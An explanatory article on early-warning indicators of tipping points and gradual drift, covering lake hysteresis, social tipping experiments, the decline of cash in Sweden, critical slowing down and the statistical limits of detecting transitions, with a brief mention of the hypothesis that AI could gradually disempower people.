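# Early-warning indicators of slow transitions and the limits of detecting gradual societal drift

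## Tipping points, smooth transitions and gradual drift

An early-warning indicator is a quantity computed from data that researchers expect to change before a transition. Most of these indicators were developed for abrupt shifts, in which a lake, a climate system or an animal population suddenly moves to a different condition after years in which little seemed to happen. In *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) found 887 publications on warnings of abrupt shifts between 2004 and early 2023, compared with 11 from 1960 to 2003. Their review traces the spread of the methods from ecology and climate science into many other disciplines, including some that study people.

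Societies also change without abrupt shifts, and an indicator that works for a lake may then have nothing to detect. Distinguishing these kinds of change requires a few terms, most of which can be explained using the example of one Dutch lake.

### A lake that stayed murky

Lake Veluwe is a large, shallow lake, about 1.5 metres deep on average, created by a land reclamation project in 1957. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues (2007) analysed more than thirty years of its monitoring data in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*. At first the bottom was visible throughout the lake, even in summer, and meadows of stonewort, an underwater plant, covered more than half of it. Waste-water treatment plants and streams from farmland fed the lake phosphorus, a nutrient that algae need. The meadows thinned during the 1960s and disappeared soon after 1969, by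 which time the water held more than 0.20 milligrams of phosphorus per litre. Year-round blooms of blue-green algae replaced them.

In 1979 the lake's managers cut the inflow of phosphorus from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1. Phosphorus and algae in the water soon fell to roughly a quarter of their peaks, but the water stayed murky. The first stoneworts returned around 1990, when phosphorus had dropped below 0.10 milligrams per litre, half the level at which they had disappeared. The whole lake did not become clear again until 1996, seventeen years after the cut.

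Here, a *state* is a condition to which a system returns after small disturbances. Lake Veluwe had a clear state with plants and a murky state without them. The *driver* is the slowly changing outside condition that pushes the system, which for Lake Veluwe was the phosphorus flowing in.

Feedback holds a lake in its state. *Key concepts* (Lenton, Abrams and colleagues, 2023) defines feedback as a closed loop of causes through which a change comes back to dampen or amplify itself. *Restoring feedback* dampens a change, as when someone leans back a little on a chair and the shift in weight brings the chair upright again. *Reinforcing feedback* amplifies a change, as when Arctic warming melts sea ice and exposes dark water that absorbs more sunlight.

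In a clear shallow lake, plants hold the mud in place, take up nutrients and shelter the tiny animals that eat algae (Scheffer 2001, *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*), so a modest algal bloom tends to die back. Once the water is too dark for plants, waves and foraging fish stir up the bare mud and the fish eat the unsheltered grazers, which keeps the water too dark for plants to return. In Lake Veluwe the fish were mainly bream, and the lake cleared fully only after commercial fishing had cut their numbers by about two thirds.

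A *tipping point* is a threshold past which a system's own feedbacks carry it to a different state. *Hysteresis* is the property that undoing a change takes a larger reversal of the driver than the one that caused it. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, show how both arise from a single equation:

dx/dt = a − bx + r · xᵖ / (xᵖ + hᵖ)

Here x is the murkiness of the water, a is the inflow of nutrients and b is the rate at which nutrients leave. The last term represents recycling inside the lake, where r is its strength, h is the murkiness around which it switches on, and p sets how sharply it does so. Suppose b, r and h all equal 1 and p equals 8. As a rises slowly from zero, x rises gradually to about 0.77. When a passes 0.66, the clear state disappears and x climbs to about 1.64, even if a increases no further. Lowering a to 0.6 or 0.5 then reduces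 x very little. The water clears only when a falls below 0.39.

If p equals 3 instead, recycling never rises steeply enough to outpace removal. Each level of inflow then has exactly one resting value of x, and the lake retraces its path when the inflow falls. This is a *smooth transition*, a change that follows its driver step by step. Two lakes can therefore share every mechanism, yet only one tips because its reinforcing feedback is stronger. Depth is one factor. According to Scheffer and colleagues, shallow lakes can show pronounced hysteresis where deeper ones may respond smoothly.

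Researchers dispute how often real lakes tip. Ibelings and colleagues concede that field data alone cannot demonstrate cause and effect, and they suspect that high nitrogen levels may have delayed the plants' return. In *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) tested the theory on 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States. They reasoned that if two states exist, averaging several years of data should sort the lakes into two clusters. Instead, the averages moved closer to a single line, and in the 99 lakes with five years of data, nutrients explained more than 80% of the variation in chlorophyll, a proxy for the amount of algae.

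Satellite records also suggest that lasting shifts are uncommon in lakes. Gilarranz, Narwani and colleagues (2022), in *Regime shifts, trends, and variability of lake productivity at a global scale*, found few among 1,015 lakes worldwide, though they were becoming more frequent. Soranno, Hanly and colleagues (2025), in *Abrupt changes in algal biomass of thousands of US lakes*, examined 24,452 lakes over 34 years. About 71% showed abrupt changes that later reversed, and only 13% had the potential for a lasting shift.

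These studies all measure algae, and a survey of chlorophyll could miss the kind of hysteresis seen in Lake Veluwe. The lake's algae also responded promptly when phosphorus fell, but the water was slower to clear, because of stirred-up mud, and the plants were slower to return. Even so, the lake is better evidence for how hysteresis works than for how common it is, and slow pressure on a system doesn't necessarily mean it has a tipping point.

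### Four shapes of change

Some social changes happen abruptly at a threshold. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that produced such a jump. The researchers recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random, showed both the same face and asked each to type a name for it. Pairs earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't, so every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who pushed a new name. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members, only 6% of the other participants, on average, were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31%, most of the others switched, and one of these groups had only one more confederate than a group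 that did not switch.

The restoring feedback here is the disadvantage of being out of step with everyone else, which favours the new name once enough people have switched. Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25% threshold to hold everywhere, since people outside a laboratory are more attached to their habits than participants are to a made-up name. The experiment establishes only a threshold. It does not show whether the old name would have come back after the confederates left, which is what would determine whether there was hysteresis.

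The least dramatic kind of change is smooth and reversible. If a town swimming pool raises its ticket price a little each year, it loses a few visitors each time, and cutting the price by about as much as it rose brings most of them back. Attendance figures show the decline as it happens, so nobody needs a sophisticated warning.

A smooth change can become hard to undo if the services needed to reverse it disappear along the way. Something like this has happened to cash in Sweden. In the *Payments Report 2026* from the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, 5% of people said they had used cash for their latest purchase in a shop. Cash use fell without a sharp break in any single year, but the services that support it shrank too. Finextra's *Swedish central bank calls for legislation to protect cash* reports that one private company transports cash and that banks have no duty to accept deposits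 of notes from the public. When a cash-machine operator ran into trouble in 2025, the Riksbank reports, cash was much harder to obtain for several months.

The share of Swedes with a negative view of the decline of cash rose from 36% in 2022 to 44% a year later, and it has stayed near that level. Each shopper's choice to pay by card was small and sensible, but together these choices removed an option that a large minority valued. By 2025 the central bank's governor, Erik Thedéen, was calling the cash infrastructure "very vulnerable" and asking for urgent legislation, according to Payment Expert (2025).

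*Gradual drift* means slow change in one direction that may have no threshold and no pull back to the old state. The decline of cash in Sweden may be an example. Fewer cash users mean fewer cash machines, which in turn means fewer cash users, and this loop could have a tipping point further along. The decline so far cannot show whether it does, because a system that has not reached its threshold can look the same as one that has none. The distinction matters less to the people affected than to theorists, because a smooth decline can also be irreversible. Abrams, Lenton and colleagues (2023), in *Glossary*, call a change irreversible if recovery takes significantly longer than the change itself did.

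One large shock can cause a jump without any slow driver. Suppose a flood closes a market square for a year and the traders rent stalls in the next town. When the square reopens, too few traders return to attract shoppers, and without shoppers the other traders stay away. The market was healthy the week before the flood. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, expect no change in the record before such a shock, however good the data.

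In practice, a slow driver often weakens a system before a shock tips it. Scheffer and colleagues describe Caribbean coral reefs where heavy fishing had removed most of the fish that eat algae. Sea urchins multiplied and did the grazing instead. A hurricane wrecked many reefs in 1981, and the corals began to grow back because the urchins kept the algae down. Then a disease killed most of the urchins, the last grazers, and algae smothered the reefs. A reef ecologist could perhaps have measured the growing dependence on one species, but predicting the disease would have been harder.

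### What a useful indicator must do

A useful indicator has to move before the change, stay flat when no change is coming, and leave time to act. The first two requirements correspond to the *hit rate*, which is the share of real transitions that the indicator flagged, and the *false-alarm rate*, which is the share of non-transitions that it flagged. Suppose an agency watches 100 clear lakes for a decade and 20 turn murky. If the indicator raised an alarm at 15 of those 20 and at 8 of the 80 that stayed clear, its hit rate is 75% and its false-alarm rate is 10%.

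The hit rate and the false-alarm rate have to be read together, since an alarm that sounds at every lake has a perfect hit rate. A more sensitive setting catches more transitions but also flags more healthy lakes. The right setting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A missed transition can take decades to reverse, as at Lake Veluwe. False alarms do less obvious harm, because they can lead people to ignore later warnings. Global Tipping Points' *Early warning signals in social-ecological systems* (2023) cites Paul Ehrlich's 1968 predictions of famine and later forecasts of peak oil, which did not come true and left the public mistrustful.

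*Lead time* is the time between a usable warning and the point after which reversal becomes hard. An alarm at Lake Veluwe in 1965 would have given its managers about five years before the plants were gone. They made their large cut in phosphorus about a decade after the loss, so even a good alarm might have left them too little time unless they had also acted faster. Warnings also seldom include a date for the shift. Many indicators rest on critical slowing down, the tendency of some systems to recover more slowly from small disturbances as a tipping point nears. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes stress that such signals show growing instability but not when the shift will come. Analysts can therefore measure lead time only in past cases, and must hope that the next case resembles them.

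All three measures are easiest to apply to a jump, because it has a date. Gradual drift has no single event to count as a hit, so the end of the lead time is a matter of judgement. For the decline of cash in Sweden, it could be the day the last cash transport company closes or the day most shops stop taking notes.

Firms in the European Union and the mostly wealthy OECD countries are adopting AI at an accelerating rate, according to *The Agentic Economy* (2026). *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that even incremental progress in AI could erode human influence over society's main systems. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts this hypothesis with the older fear of a sudden AI takeover. If the hypothesis is right, people would need an indicator that changes while the loss is still easy to reverse.

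## Why some systems recover more slowly before they tip

A lake close to its tipping point can look as clear as one far from it. But the feedback that restores the lake after a disturbance weakens as the driver moves it towards the threshold. In a 2024 review, Dakos and colleagues compare the system to a ball in a well. When the sides are steep, a nudged ball soon rolls back to the bottom. As the sides flatten, the ball takes longer to return from the same nudge, and at the tipping point no slope remains to bring it back.

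A system's *recovery rate* is the speed at which it returns to its usual state after a disturbance, and it falls towards zero during critical slowing down. The most direct way to detect this slowing is to disturb the system on purpose and time its recovery. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, point out that very small disturbances are enough, so the test need not tip the system. But nobody can run such tests on an ocean current, and few agencies could run them on every lake. Most researchers instead rely on disturbances from weather and other chance events, and look for the effects of slow recovery in ordinary records.

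### Two formulas for slow recovery

Near its usual state, a system under constant small disturbances approximately follows this equation:

dx = −k x dt + s dW

Here x is the distance from the usual state, and dx is its change over a very short time dt. The recovery rate k sets how strongly the system is pulled back towards zero. The last term is the noise, where dW is a random push, equally likely to be up or down and unrelated to earlier pushes, and s sets the strength of the pushes. Without noise, a displacement shrinks to a fraction exp(−kt) of its original size after time t. After a year, about 86% of a disturbance has gone if k is 2 per year, but only about 18% if k is 0.2.

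The variance of x is its average squared distance from the usual state. Noise adds s² to the variance per unit of time, and the pull removes 2k times the current variance. The two balance when the variance equals s²/(2k).

Lag-1 autocorrelation measures how strongly each observation resembles the one before it. After one sampling interval, a fraction exp(−k × interval) of the earlier displacement remains, and the rest of the new observation is noise added since then. The lag-1 autocorrelation is therefore exp(−k × interval). As the recovery rate k falls to zero, the autocorrelation rises to 1 and the variance grows without limit.

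The variance also depends on s, so rougher weather can raise the variance even if the system recovers just as quickly as before. Boettner and Boers (2022), in *Critical slowing down in dynamical systems driven by nonstationary correlated noise*, conclude that both indicators must rise before analysts can infer slower recovery.

Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, list the conditions this reasoning depends on. A slowly changing driver must cause the system to lose stability, and it must keep moving in a consistent direction. The noise must be small and fairly simple, and the data must be good and frequent enough to estimate the recovery rate. Some transitions don't meet these conditions and may come without warning.

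### Most of the change comes late

The standard model of a tipping point has only one more ingredient:

dx = (m − x²) dt + s dW

The number m is the driver's remaining distance from the threshold. While m is positive, x rests at √m, where m − x² equals zero. A second balance point, at −√m, is unstable. If x drops below it, x keeps falling, as a lake does when it shifts to its other state. As m shrinks, the two points move closer together until they merge at m = 0 and then vanish.

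Substituting x = √m + y, where y is a small displacement, turns m − x² into −2√m·y − y². The y² term is negligible, which leaves a pull of −2√m·y, so the recovery rate is k = 2√m. The table shows how the two indicators change if m falls steadily from 1 to 0 over a century and the sampling interval is one unit of the model's time.

| Year | m | Recovery rate k | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
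| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.25 s² |
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.24 | 0.35 s² |
| 96 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 1.25 s² |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 2.5 s² |

By the halfway point, the autocorrelation has risen by only about 0.11. It doesn't pass 0.5 until year 88, and the variance doubles between years 96 and 99. Scheffer and colleagues stressed in a 2009 review that slowing usually starts far from the threshold. That is true here too, since k has fallen by 29% at the halfway point, but this early fall is hard to see in the indicators.

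Random pushes may tip the system before the clearest part of the signal appears. If s is 0.1, then in year 99 x fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.16 around a resting point only 0.2 above the unstable point, so a run of downward pushes would probably have tipped the system before then.

Infrequent sampling hides even more of the signal. With observations five time units apart, the autocorrelation starts near zero and reaches only 0.14 by year 96. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, advise sampling at intervals shorter than the system's slowest recovery time. They also note that many monitoring programmes deliberately space out their samples to avoid autocorrelation, which the indicator needs.

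### Computing the indicators from a record

Analysts usually have a record of a system's behaviour but no equation that describes it. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues demonstrated the usual procedure for such records on simulated data, so they knew that a tipping point existed and when the system crossed it. They modelled a grazed resource, such as pasture, and raised the grazing rate steadily over 1,000 time steps. The resource collapsed at about step 970, and they analysed only the steps before that.

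The researchers first removed the trend, because the amount of pasture was already declining and a trend makes neighbouring observations look alike even if the system has no memory. For example, if pure noise with a standard deviation of 1 also climbs by 3.5 over the period, its measured autocorrelation is about 0.5 instead of 0. They drew a smooth curve through the data and kept only the differences between the data and the curve. A stiff curve can leave part of the trend behind, while a very flexible one also removes the slow fluctuations that critical slowing down produces.

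Simulations allow a cleaner method, in which Boettner and Boers ran their model again without noise and subtracted that run from the original. Real epidemics have no noise-free version, so *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals* (2025) uses the average of preceding observations, which a health agency could compute as cases come in.

Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues then computed the indicators in a sliding window of 485 observations, half the record. They moved the window forward one step at a time and calculated each indicator at every step, which produced a series showing how the indicator changed. Short windows give unreliable values. An autocorrelation of 0.24 has a standard error of at least 0.14 in a window of 50 observations, according to the formulas in George, Kachhara and Ambika (2021), *Early warning signals for critical transitions in complex systems*.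 That error is larger than the whole rise in the table's first 50 years. With 485 observations the error is about 0.04, but the record then contains only two windows that do not overlap. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes suggest at least 30 to 50 observations per window, and treat half the record as a starting point that analysts should check.

Analysts then measure how consistently the indicator rises, usually with *Kendall's tau*. They compare every pair of values in the indicator series, subtract the number of pairs in which the later value is lower from the number in which it is higher, and divide by the total number of pairs. For the values 0.20, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.40, five pairs rise and one falls, so tau is 4/6, or 0.67. A tau of 1 means the indicator rose at every step, and −1 means it fell at every step. In the pasture data, the tau for autocorrelation was 0.94.

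A high tau is weak evidence by itself. Neighbouring windows share almost all their data, so the indicator drifts up or down for long stretches even when the system isn't changing, and a chance upward drift produces a high tau. *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ* (Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu, 2022) shows that tau also depends on the window, the sampling rate and the length of the record. A tau of 0.6 in one study may therefore be weaker evidence than the same value in another.

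Analysts deal with this by computing tau for *surrogate series*, artificial records that resemble the original but contain no lasting change in recovery. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues fitted a model with constant memory to the detrended data and generated 1,000 series from it. Boettner and Boers used *phase randomisation*, which splits the record into waves of different frequencies, shifts each by a random amount without changing its strength, and adds them together again. The new record has the same overall variance and autocorrelation, but without any trend in them. Analysts often call a rise significant if fewer than 5% of the surrogates show one as strong.

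By this test, the rise in the pasture's autocorrelation was a clear warning, since at most one surrogate in a thousand matched it. The rise in standard deviation, the other main indicator, had a p-value of 0.073 and missed the 5% threshold, even though the simulated pasture was heading for a known tipping point and had a longer record than most lakes do.

### How the choices change the answer

Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues repeated the analysis with windows from 25% to 75% of the record and with many degrees of smoothing. Autocorrelation rose in every combination. Standard deviation sometimes fell when the smoothing curve was very flexible, probably because the curve had absorbed most of the variation.

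Window length can reverse an indicator's trend. In the laboratory epidemic described in *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic*, researchers sampled warming populations every three days. Six-day and fifteen-day windows gave broadly similar results, but thirty-day windows often produced falling indicators. The researchers considered these results unreliable because the longer window left only ten observations.

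An analyst who tries several windows, smoothing methods and indicators, then reports only the strongest rise, will find warnings too often. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes therefore ask researchers to publish results across the full range of choices, including negative ones. Another approach uses no windows. *Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series* (2026) estimates a steady increase in memory from a whole Greenland ice-core record and plots this estimate beside the results from three window lengths.

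Surrogate tests can also mislead, because their results depend on the assumptions used to build the surrogates. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that phase randomisation may be unsuitable for records with gaps. In *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025) generated pure noise and averaged it over a growing number of series, as happens when a monitoring network expands. Autocorrelation rose significantly, even though there was no system that could slow down. Surrogates that do not reproduce such changes in data collection can make an artefact look like a warning.

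### From a trend to a date

Squaring k = 2√m gives k² = 4m, so if the driver moves at a steady pace, k² falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the tipping point. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) extends such a line forward to predict whether a system will tip within a chosen period.

In the century-long example, the autocorrelations at the start and in year 50 correspond to k² values of 4 and 2, and the line correctly reaches zero in year 100. If the analyst measures an autocorrelation of 0.20 in year 50 instead of 0.24, an error of about the size expected with 485 observations, the line reaches zero around year 142. If the analyst measures 0.29, it reaches zero in year 81. Small errors in the autocorrelation can therefore move the forecast by decades, even with a correct model and a perfect measurement at the start.

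In real forecasts, the driver may also speed up, stall or reverse. The straight line holds only near the threshold, as *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025) shows, so early data can mislead. Removing the trend within each window also removes some genuine autocorrelation, and *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points* (2025) finds that this makes the estimated date later. A late estimate is more dangerous than an early one because it makes people think they have more time than they do.

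The late rise in variance can help detect an approaching tipping point. In the standard model, the variance doubles each time m falls to a quarter of its value. In *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, Masuda (2026) tests whether the variance follows such a steepening curve or a straight line, and issues a forecast only if the curve fits better, which helps avoid false alarms when variance is rising for other reasons. In simulations, the method detected approaching tipping points well but estimated their timing less accurately.

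### Indicators that do not rest on slowing

Close to a threshold, a system is pulled back to its resting state more weakly from one side than from the other. In the standard model with m = 0.04, x rests at 0.2. After an upward push of 0.1, the pull back is 0.05, but after an equal push downwards, towards the unstable point, it is only 0.03. When m is 1, the two pulls are nearly equal, at 0.21 and 0.19. As the threshold nears, the system therefore stays longer on the side towards the unstable point, and its observations become lopsided.

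*Skewness* measures this lopsidedness. It can rise or fall, depending on whether the other state lies above or below the present one. In the pasture data, skewness moved in the expected direction, but the trend could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.8).

Stronger noise can push a system into its other state and back, which researchers call *flickering*. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues simulated this by making the noise five times as strong and raising the grazing rate over 10,000 steps. After about step 2,000, the pasture entered its overgrazed state more and more often. Standard deviation rose until about step 8,000 and then declined, because by then the pasture was overgrazed most of the time. Anyone watching only the standard deviation would have thought the danger was easing while the collapse was becoming permanent. Flickering is good evidence that a second state exists, but it appears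 only after the system has begun to enter that state.

Spatial patterns can provide a warning when there is no long record, because a single aerial photograph covers many places at once. Some spatial indicators still depend on slower recovery, which makes neighbouring places more alike near a tipping point, just as it does successive observations. Others depend on the particular ecosystem. Dryland plants help close neighbours by shading the soil and letting water soak in, but compete for water with plants farther away, so the vegetation forms bands or spots. Models predict that these patterns change in a regular way as the land approaches collapse. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes caution that gaps, bands and spots can all be stable under the same conditions, so a pattern alone does not show how close collapse is.

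### From magnets to lakes

Physicists knew of critical slowing down before ecologists did. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes trace it to Van Hove's work on magnets near the Curie point, the temperature at which they lose their magnetism. In 1984 the ecologist Christian Wissel applied the idea to ecosystems and proposed using measured return times to forecast where a threshold lies. He also reported that preliminary harvesting experiments on rotifers, which are microscopic water animals, agreed with the theory.

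van Nes and Scheffer (2007), in *Slow Recovery from Perturbations as a Generic Indicator*, explain why Wissel's result is so general. On one side of the threshold the resting state is stable, so small displacements shrink. At the threshold itself it is neither stable nor unstable, so they neither shrink nor grow. In any model whose equations vary smoothly, the recovery rate must therefore fall gradually to zero on the way.

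Researchers made little use of this for about twenty years. Then Held and Kleinen applied it to climate in 2004, and in 2006 Carpenter and Brock showed in theory that rising variance could precede a shift in a lake. Van Nes and Scheffer then analyzed six ecological models. In a 2009 review, Scheffer and colleagues combined this work and argued that lakes, climates, epileptic brains and financial markets should show similar symptoms near a critical threshold, whatever their details. At that time most of the work used simple models, and the proof from controlled experiments came from lasers and neurons.

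Van Nes and Scheffer noted in 2007 that recovery also slows near some thresholds that bring no jump, and even where a system only becomes more sensitive to its driver. Even a correct measurement of slowing therefore cannot by itself show that a tipping point is ahead.

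## Transitions without warnings, and warnings without transitions

A system can change state even though the pull towards its usual state has not weakened. The pull can also weaken in a system that never changes state. Indicators that rely on critical slowing down can therefore miss real transitions and give false alarms, even when the data are perfect.

### Shocks and chance

A single large shock can carry a system past its unstable balance point. In the standard model of the previous section, with m = 1, x rests at 1 and the unstable point lies at −1, so a sudden downward shock of more than 2 tips the system. The distance between the two points and the recovery rate both equal 2√m. A fall in the recovery rate therefore means that a smaller shock would tip the system, but it doesn't indicate when a shock will arrive.

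Many small pushes can have the same effect if enough of them happen to point the same way. Researchers call this *noise-induced tipping*. If m stays at 0.25 and the noise strength s at 0.3, the recovery rate stays at 1, and neither autocorrelation nor variance has a trend. Chance can still tip the system, after an average of about 255 time units according to Kramers' formula, a standard approximation for such waiting times. With s at 0.2, the average wait is about 26,000 units.

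The waiting time depends on the height of the barrier, the ridge that the ball must climb to leave its well. Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, show that the barrier shrinks proportionally faster than the recovery rate near a threshold of this kind. If m falls to a quarter of its value, the recovery rate halves but the barrier shrinks to an eighth. The risk of a chance escape can therefore grow much faster than the slower recovery suggests.

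*Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions* (2021) describes a related puzzle from physics. Many abrupt transitions resemble boiling, in which a substance jumps between two distinct phases, but critical slowing down belongs to a different class, which includes the gradual loss of magnetism at the Curie point. The paper looks for a link in metastable states, such as water that is still liquid above its boiling point. Such water would show critical slowing down only near the limit of overheating, and in an ordinary pan bubbles form long before that. Noisy systems may likewise jump before they have slowed much.

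Chance jumps also make the indicators look more reliable than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) reports simulations in which conditions stayed constant and some systems jumped by chance. Those systems were more likely than the others to show rising variance and autocorrelation beforehand. A researcher who looks back through the records of famous collapses will therefore tend to find warnings, even if the systems weren't weakening.

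J. M. Drake suggested that this pattern might be used to forecast chance jumps. Boettiger and Hastings (2013) replied in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* with a simulated system that had only one resting state and so could not tip. They selected the records that had at some point strayed about 3.6 standard deviations from rest, and computed the indicators for the observations just before. Kendall's tau again tended to be positive. A system needs a run of pushes in one direction to get that far from rest, and such a run raises both indicators. The run is also short, so a manager who saw the signal would have little time to act on it.

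### When the driver moves too fast

In *rate-induced tipping*, a system's equilibrium remains stable but shifts too quickly for the system to follow. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2015) gives the example of a peat soil model in which the soil has a stable state at every fixed temperature but abruptly releases carbon if the air warms faster than a critical rate.

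A small change to the standard model shows what happens to recovery. Set m to 1, slide the whole well upwards at speed v, and let z be the distance of x from the well's moving centre. Then:

dz = (1 − v − z²) dt + s dW

This is the standard model with 1 − v in place of m. At v = 0.75 the system trails behind the bottom of the well, and its recovery rate has dropped from 2 to 1. Above v = 1 it has no resting point and falls out of the well. So if the speed rises gradually, the system's recovery slows before it tips.

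Ritchie and Sieber studied a brief burst of speed instead. Their well moved three units in total and peaked at a speed of about 2.8, but the burst was so short that a system without noise did not tip. With a little noise, about 36% of the simulated systems tipped. Autocorrelation had only just begun to rise when the well was moving fastest, and variance rose later still. Both indicators still rose before tipping, which was most likely about 1.5 time units after the peak speed.

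That is a short lead time, since an ordinary disturbance takes 1.5 units to decay by 95%. Ritchie and Sieber also computed the indicators from the probabilities of all possible outcomes. Someone watching one real system must estimate the indicators from a window of past observations, which would blur such a late rise.

A newer method also uses the record of the driver. Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping*, found that autocorrelation and variance rose in fast-driven systems whether or not they went on to tip. For their own indicator, they fit a simplified model to the system and its driver together and track the model's error, which grows when the system stops keeping up with the driver.

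The researchers tested the indicator on ten runs of a NASA climate model. In two of them, the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries heat northwards, became much weaker. When the researchers used the flow of sea ice through the Denmark Strait as the driver, the indicator rose markedly around 2150 in those two runs and stayed fairly small in the other eight. They concede that the rise can be hard to interpret without runs that do not tip, and there is no such comparison for the real Atlantic. Using the indicator also requires knowing which driver matters.

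Rietkerk and colleagues exclude noise-induced and rate-induced tipping from their 2025 assessment, arguing that early-warning indicators cannot anticipate either kind. For rate-induced tipping, this claim is too strong in theory, since Ritchie and Sieber found a rise in the indicators. It is still a reasonable rule for anyone with a single record and the usual two indicators, because the rise comes late and, in the newer tests, also appeared in systems that did not tip. Tracking how fast the driver is changing is probably more useful.

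### Watching the wrong variable

The standard model has one variable, but a lake has hundreds, and usually only some combination of them loses stability. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) analyses cases where the measured quantity mixes the variable losing stability with others that remain stable.

In the century-long example from the previous section, the weakening variable starts with a variance of 0.25 s². Suppose the measurement also picks up stable fluctuations with a variance of 2.5 s², ten times as large. An analyst who raises the alarm when variance is 50% above its starting value would do so around year 56 if the measurement captured only the weakening variable, but not until around year 98 with the stable fluctuations mixed in. In year 50 the mixed variance has risen by only 4%. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen also show that an analyst who ignores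 the mixing will underestimate how close the system is to its threshold.

According to *Choosing observables that capture critical slowing down before tipping points*, some variables in a complex system may show the opposite of the expected early-warning change. The paper's method computes the best combination of variables from the data, and it gave strong signals in a global ocean model. It needs records of many variables at once, so it cannot help a monitoring programme that measured only one.

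Early warnings can also fail when one system drives another. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* simulates a slow system that pushes on one that reacts twenty times faster. In one version, the slow system pushed only while it was itself tipping, so the fast system's driver hardly changed beforehand and its recovery rate had no earlier trend to extrapolate. Forecasts for the fast system had an AUC of about 0.5, no better than random guesses. When the slow system pushed throughout, forecasts had some skill. The paper suggests that Greenland's ice and the Atlantic circulation may be linked in the first way, because the flow of fresh water into the ocean would peak while the ice sheet was tipping.

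### Thresholds crossed long ago

Some systems change so slowly after crossing a tipping point that nobody notices the crossing. Suppose the driver in the standard model stops at m = −0.01, just past the threshold. No resting point remains, but x moves at a speed of 0.01 + x², which is very slow when x is near zero. x takes about 31 time units to pass through this stretch, whereas a disturbance at m = 1 faded to about a third of its size in half a unit. If m stops at −0.0001, the passage takes about 314 units.

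A forest can linger in this way, with old trees standing for another century after the climate has become too dry for seedlings. A monitoring team that measured how quickly the trees regrew their leaves after a storm could find nothing wrong. Rietkerk and colleagues point out that the usual indicators assume a system in a stable state, and that in real systems a long transition between states can be hard to distinguish from a stable state. Analysts also remove slow trends before computing the indicators, so they may discard the clearest sign of the decline.

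The delay gives people time to act. If managers bring m back up to 0.04, a new unstable point appears at −0.2, and any system still above it returns to its old state. But it is hard to persuade people to pay for this while the forest still looks healthy.

### Slowing without a tipping point

As van Nes and Scheffer noted, recovery can slow with no tipping point ahead. The lake equation in the first section tips when p = 8 but changes smoothly when p = 3, and the smooth version shows how misleading this slowing can be. Its recovery rate is 1 when no nutrients flow in, drops to 0.16 at an inflow of 0.46, then climbs back to about 0.8 at an inflow of 1. As recovery slows, the lake's murkiness becomes about six times as variable, and its autocorrelation, with one observation per unit of time, rises from 0.37 to 0.85.

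These are strong warnings, but no jump follows. In the lake that does tip, the recovery rate also reaches 0.16, at an inflow of about 0.658, just below the lake's threshold of 0.660. An analyst who knew only the recovery rates could not tell which lake was close to tipping.

A paper by Kéfi and colleagues, cited by Boettiger and Hastings, is titled *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*. Rietkerk and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple model of the Atlantic circulation, in which the circulation partly sustains itself by carrying salty water north. They slowly increased the inflow of fresh water, once with this feedback strong and once with it weak. The circulation tipped under strong feedback but changed smoothly and reversibly under weak feedback. Autocorrelation, variance and a third estimate of recovery all rose significantly in both cases (p < 0.01).

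Better statistics cannot remove this ambiguity, because recovery did slow in both simulations. To interpret the warning, an analyst needs separate evidence about the strength of the feedback. Rietkerk and colleagues note that simple models of the Atlantic commonly tip but the most detailed climate models rarely do, although those may be too stable.

A driver may also reverse before it reaches the threshold. In simulations from the paper on cascades, the threshold was 2 and the driver rose to either 1.5 or 2.5 before falling again. The system lost stability as the driver rose in both cases, so forecasts were much less accurate than for a driver that moved in only one direction.

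### Noise that imitates slowing

The formulas in the previous section assume that each random push is unrelated to the one before, but real disturbances often persist. For example, one dry week tends to be followed by another. If such spells become longer, the system's record will show more memory even though its recovery rate is unchanged.

Suppose the recovery rate stays at 2 while the rate at which the weather's memory fades drops from 10 per unit of time to 1. The system's autocorrelation then rises from about 0.17 to 0.60, and its variance quadruples even if the weather is no more variable overall. Both indicators have risen, so the check that Boettner and Boers call for does not expose the error.

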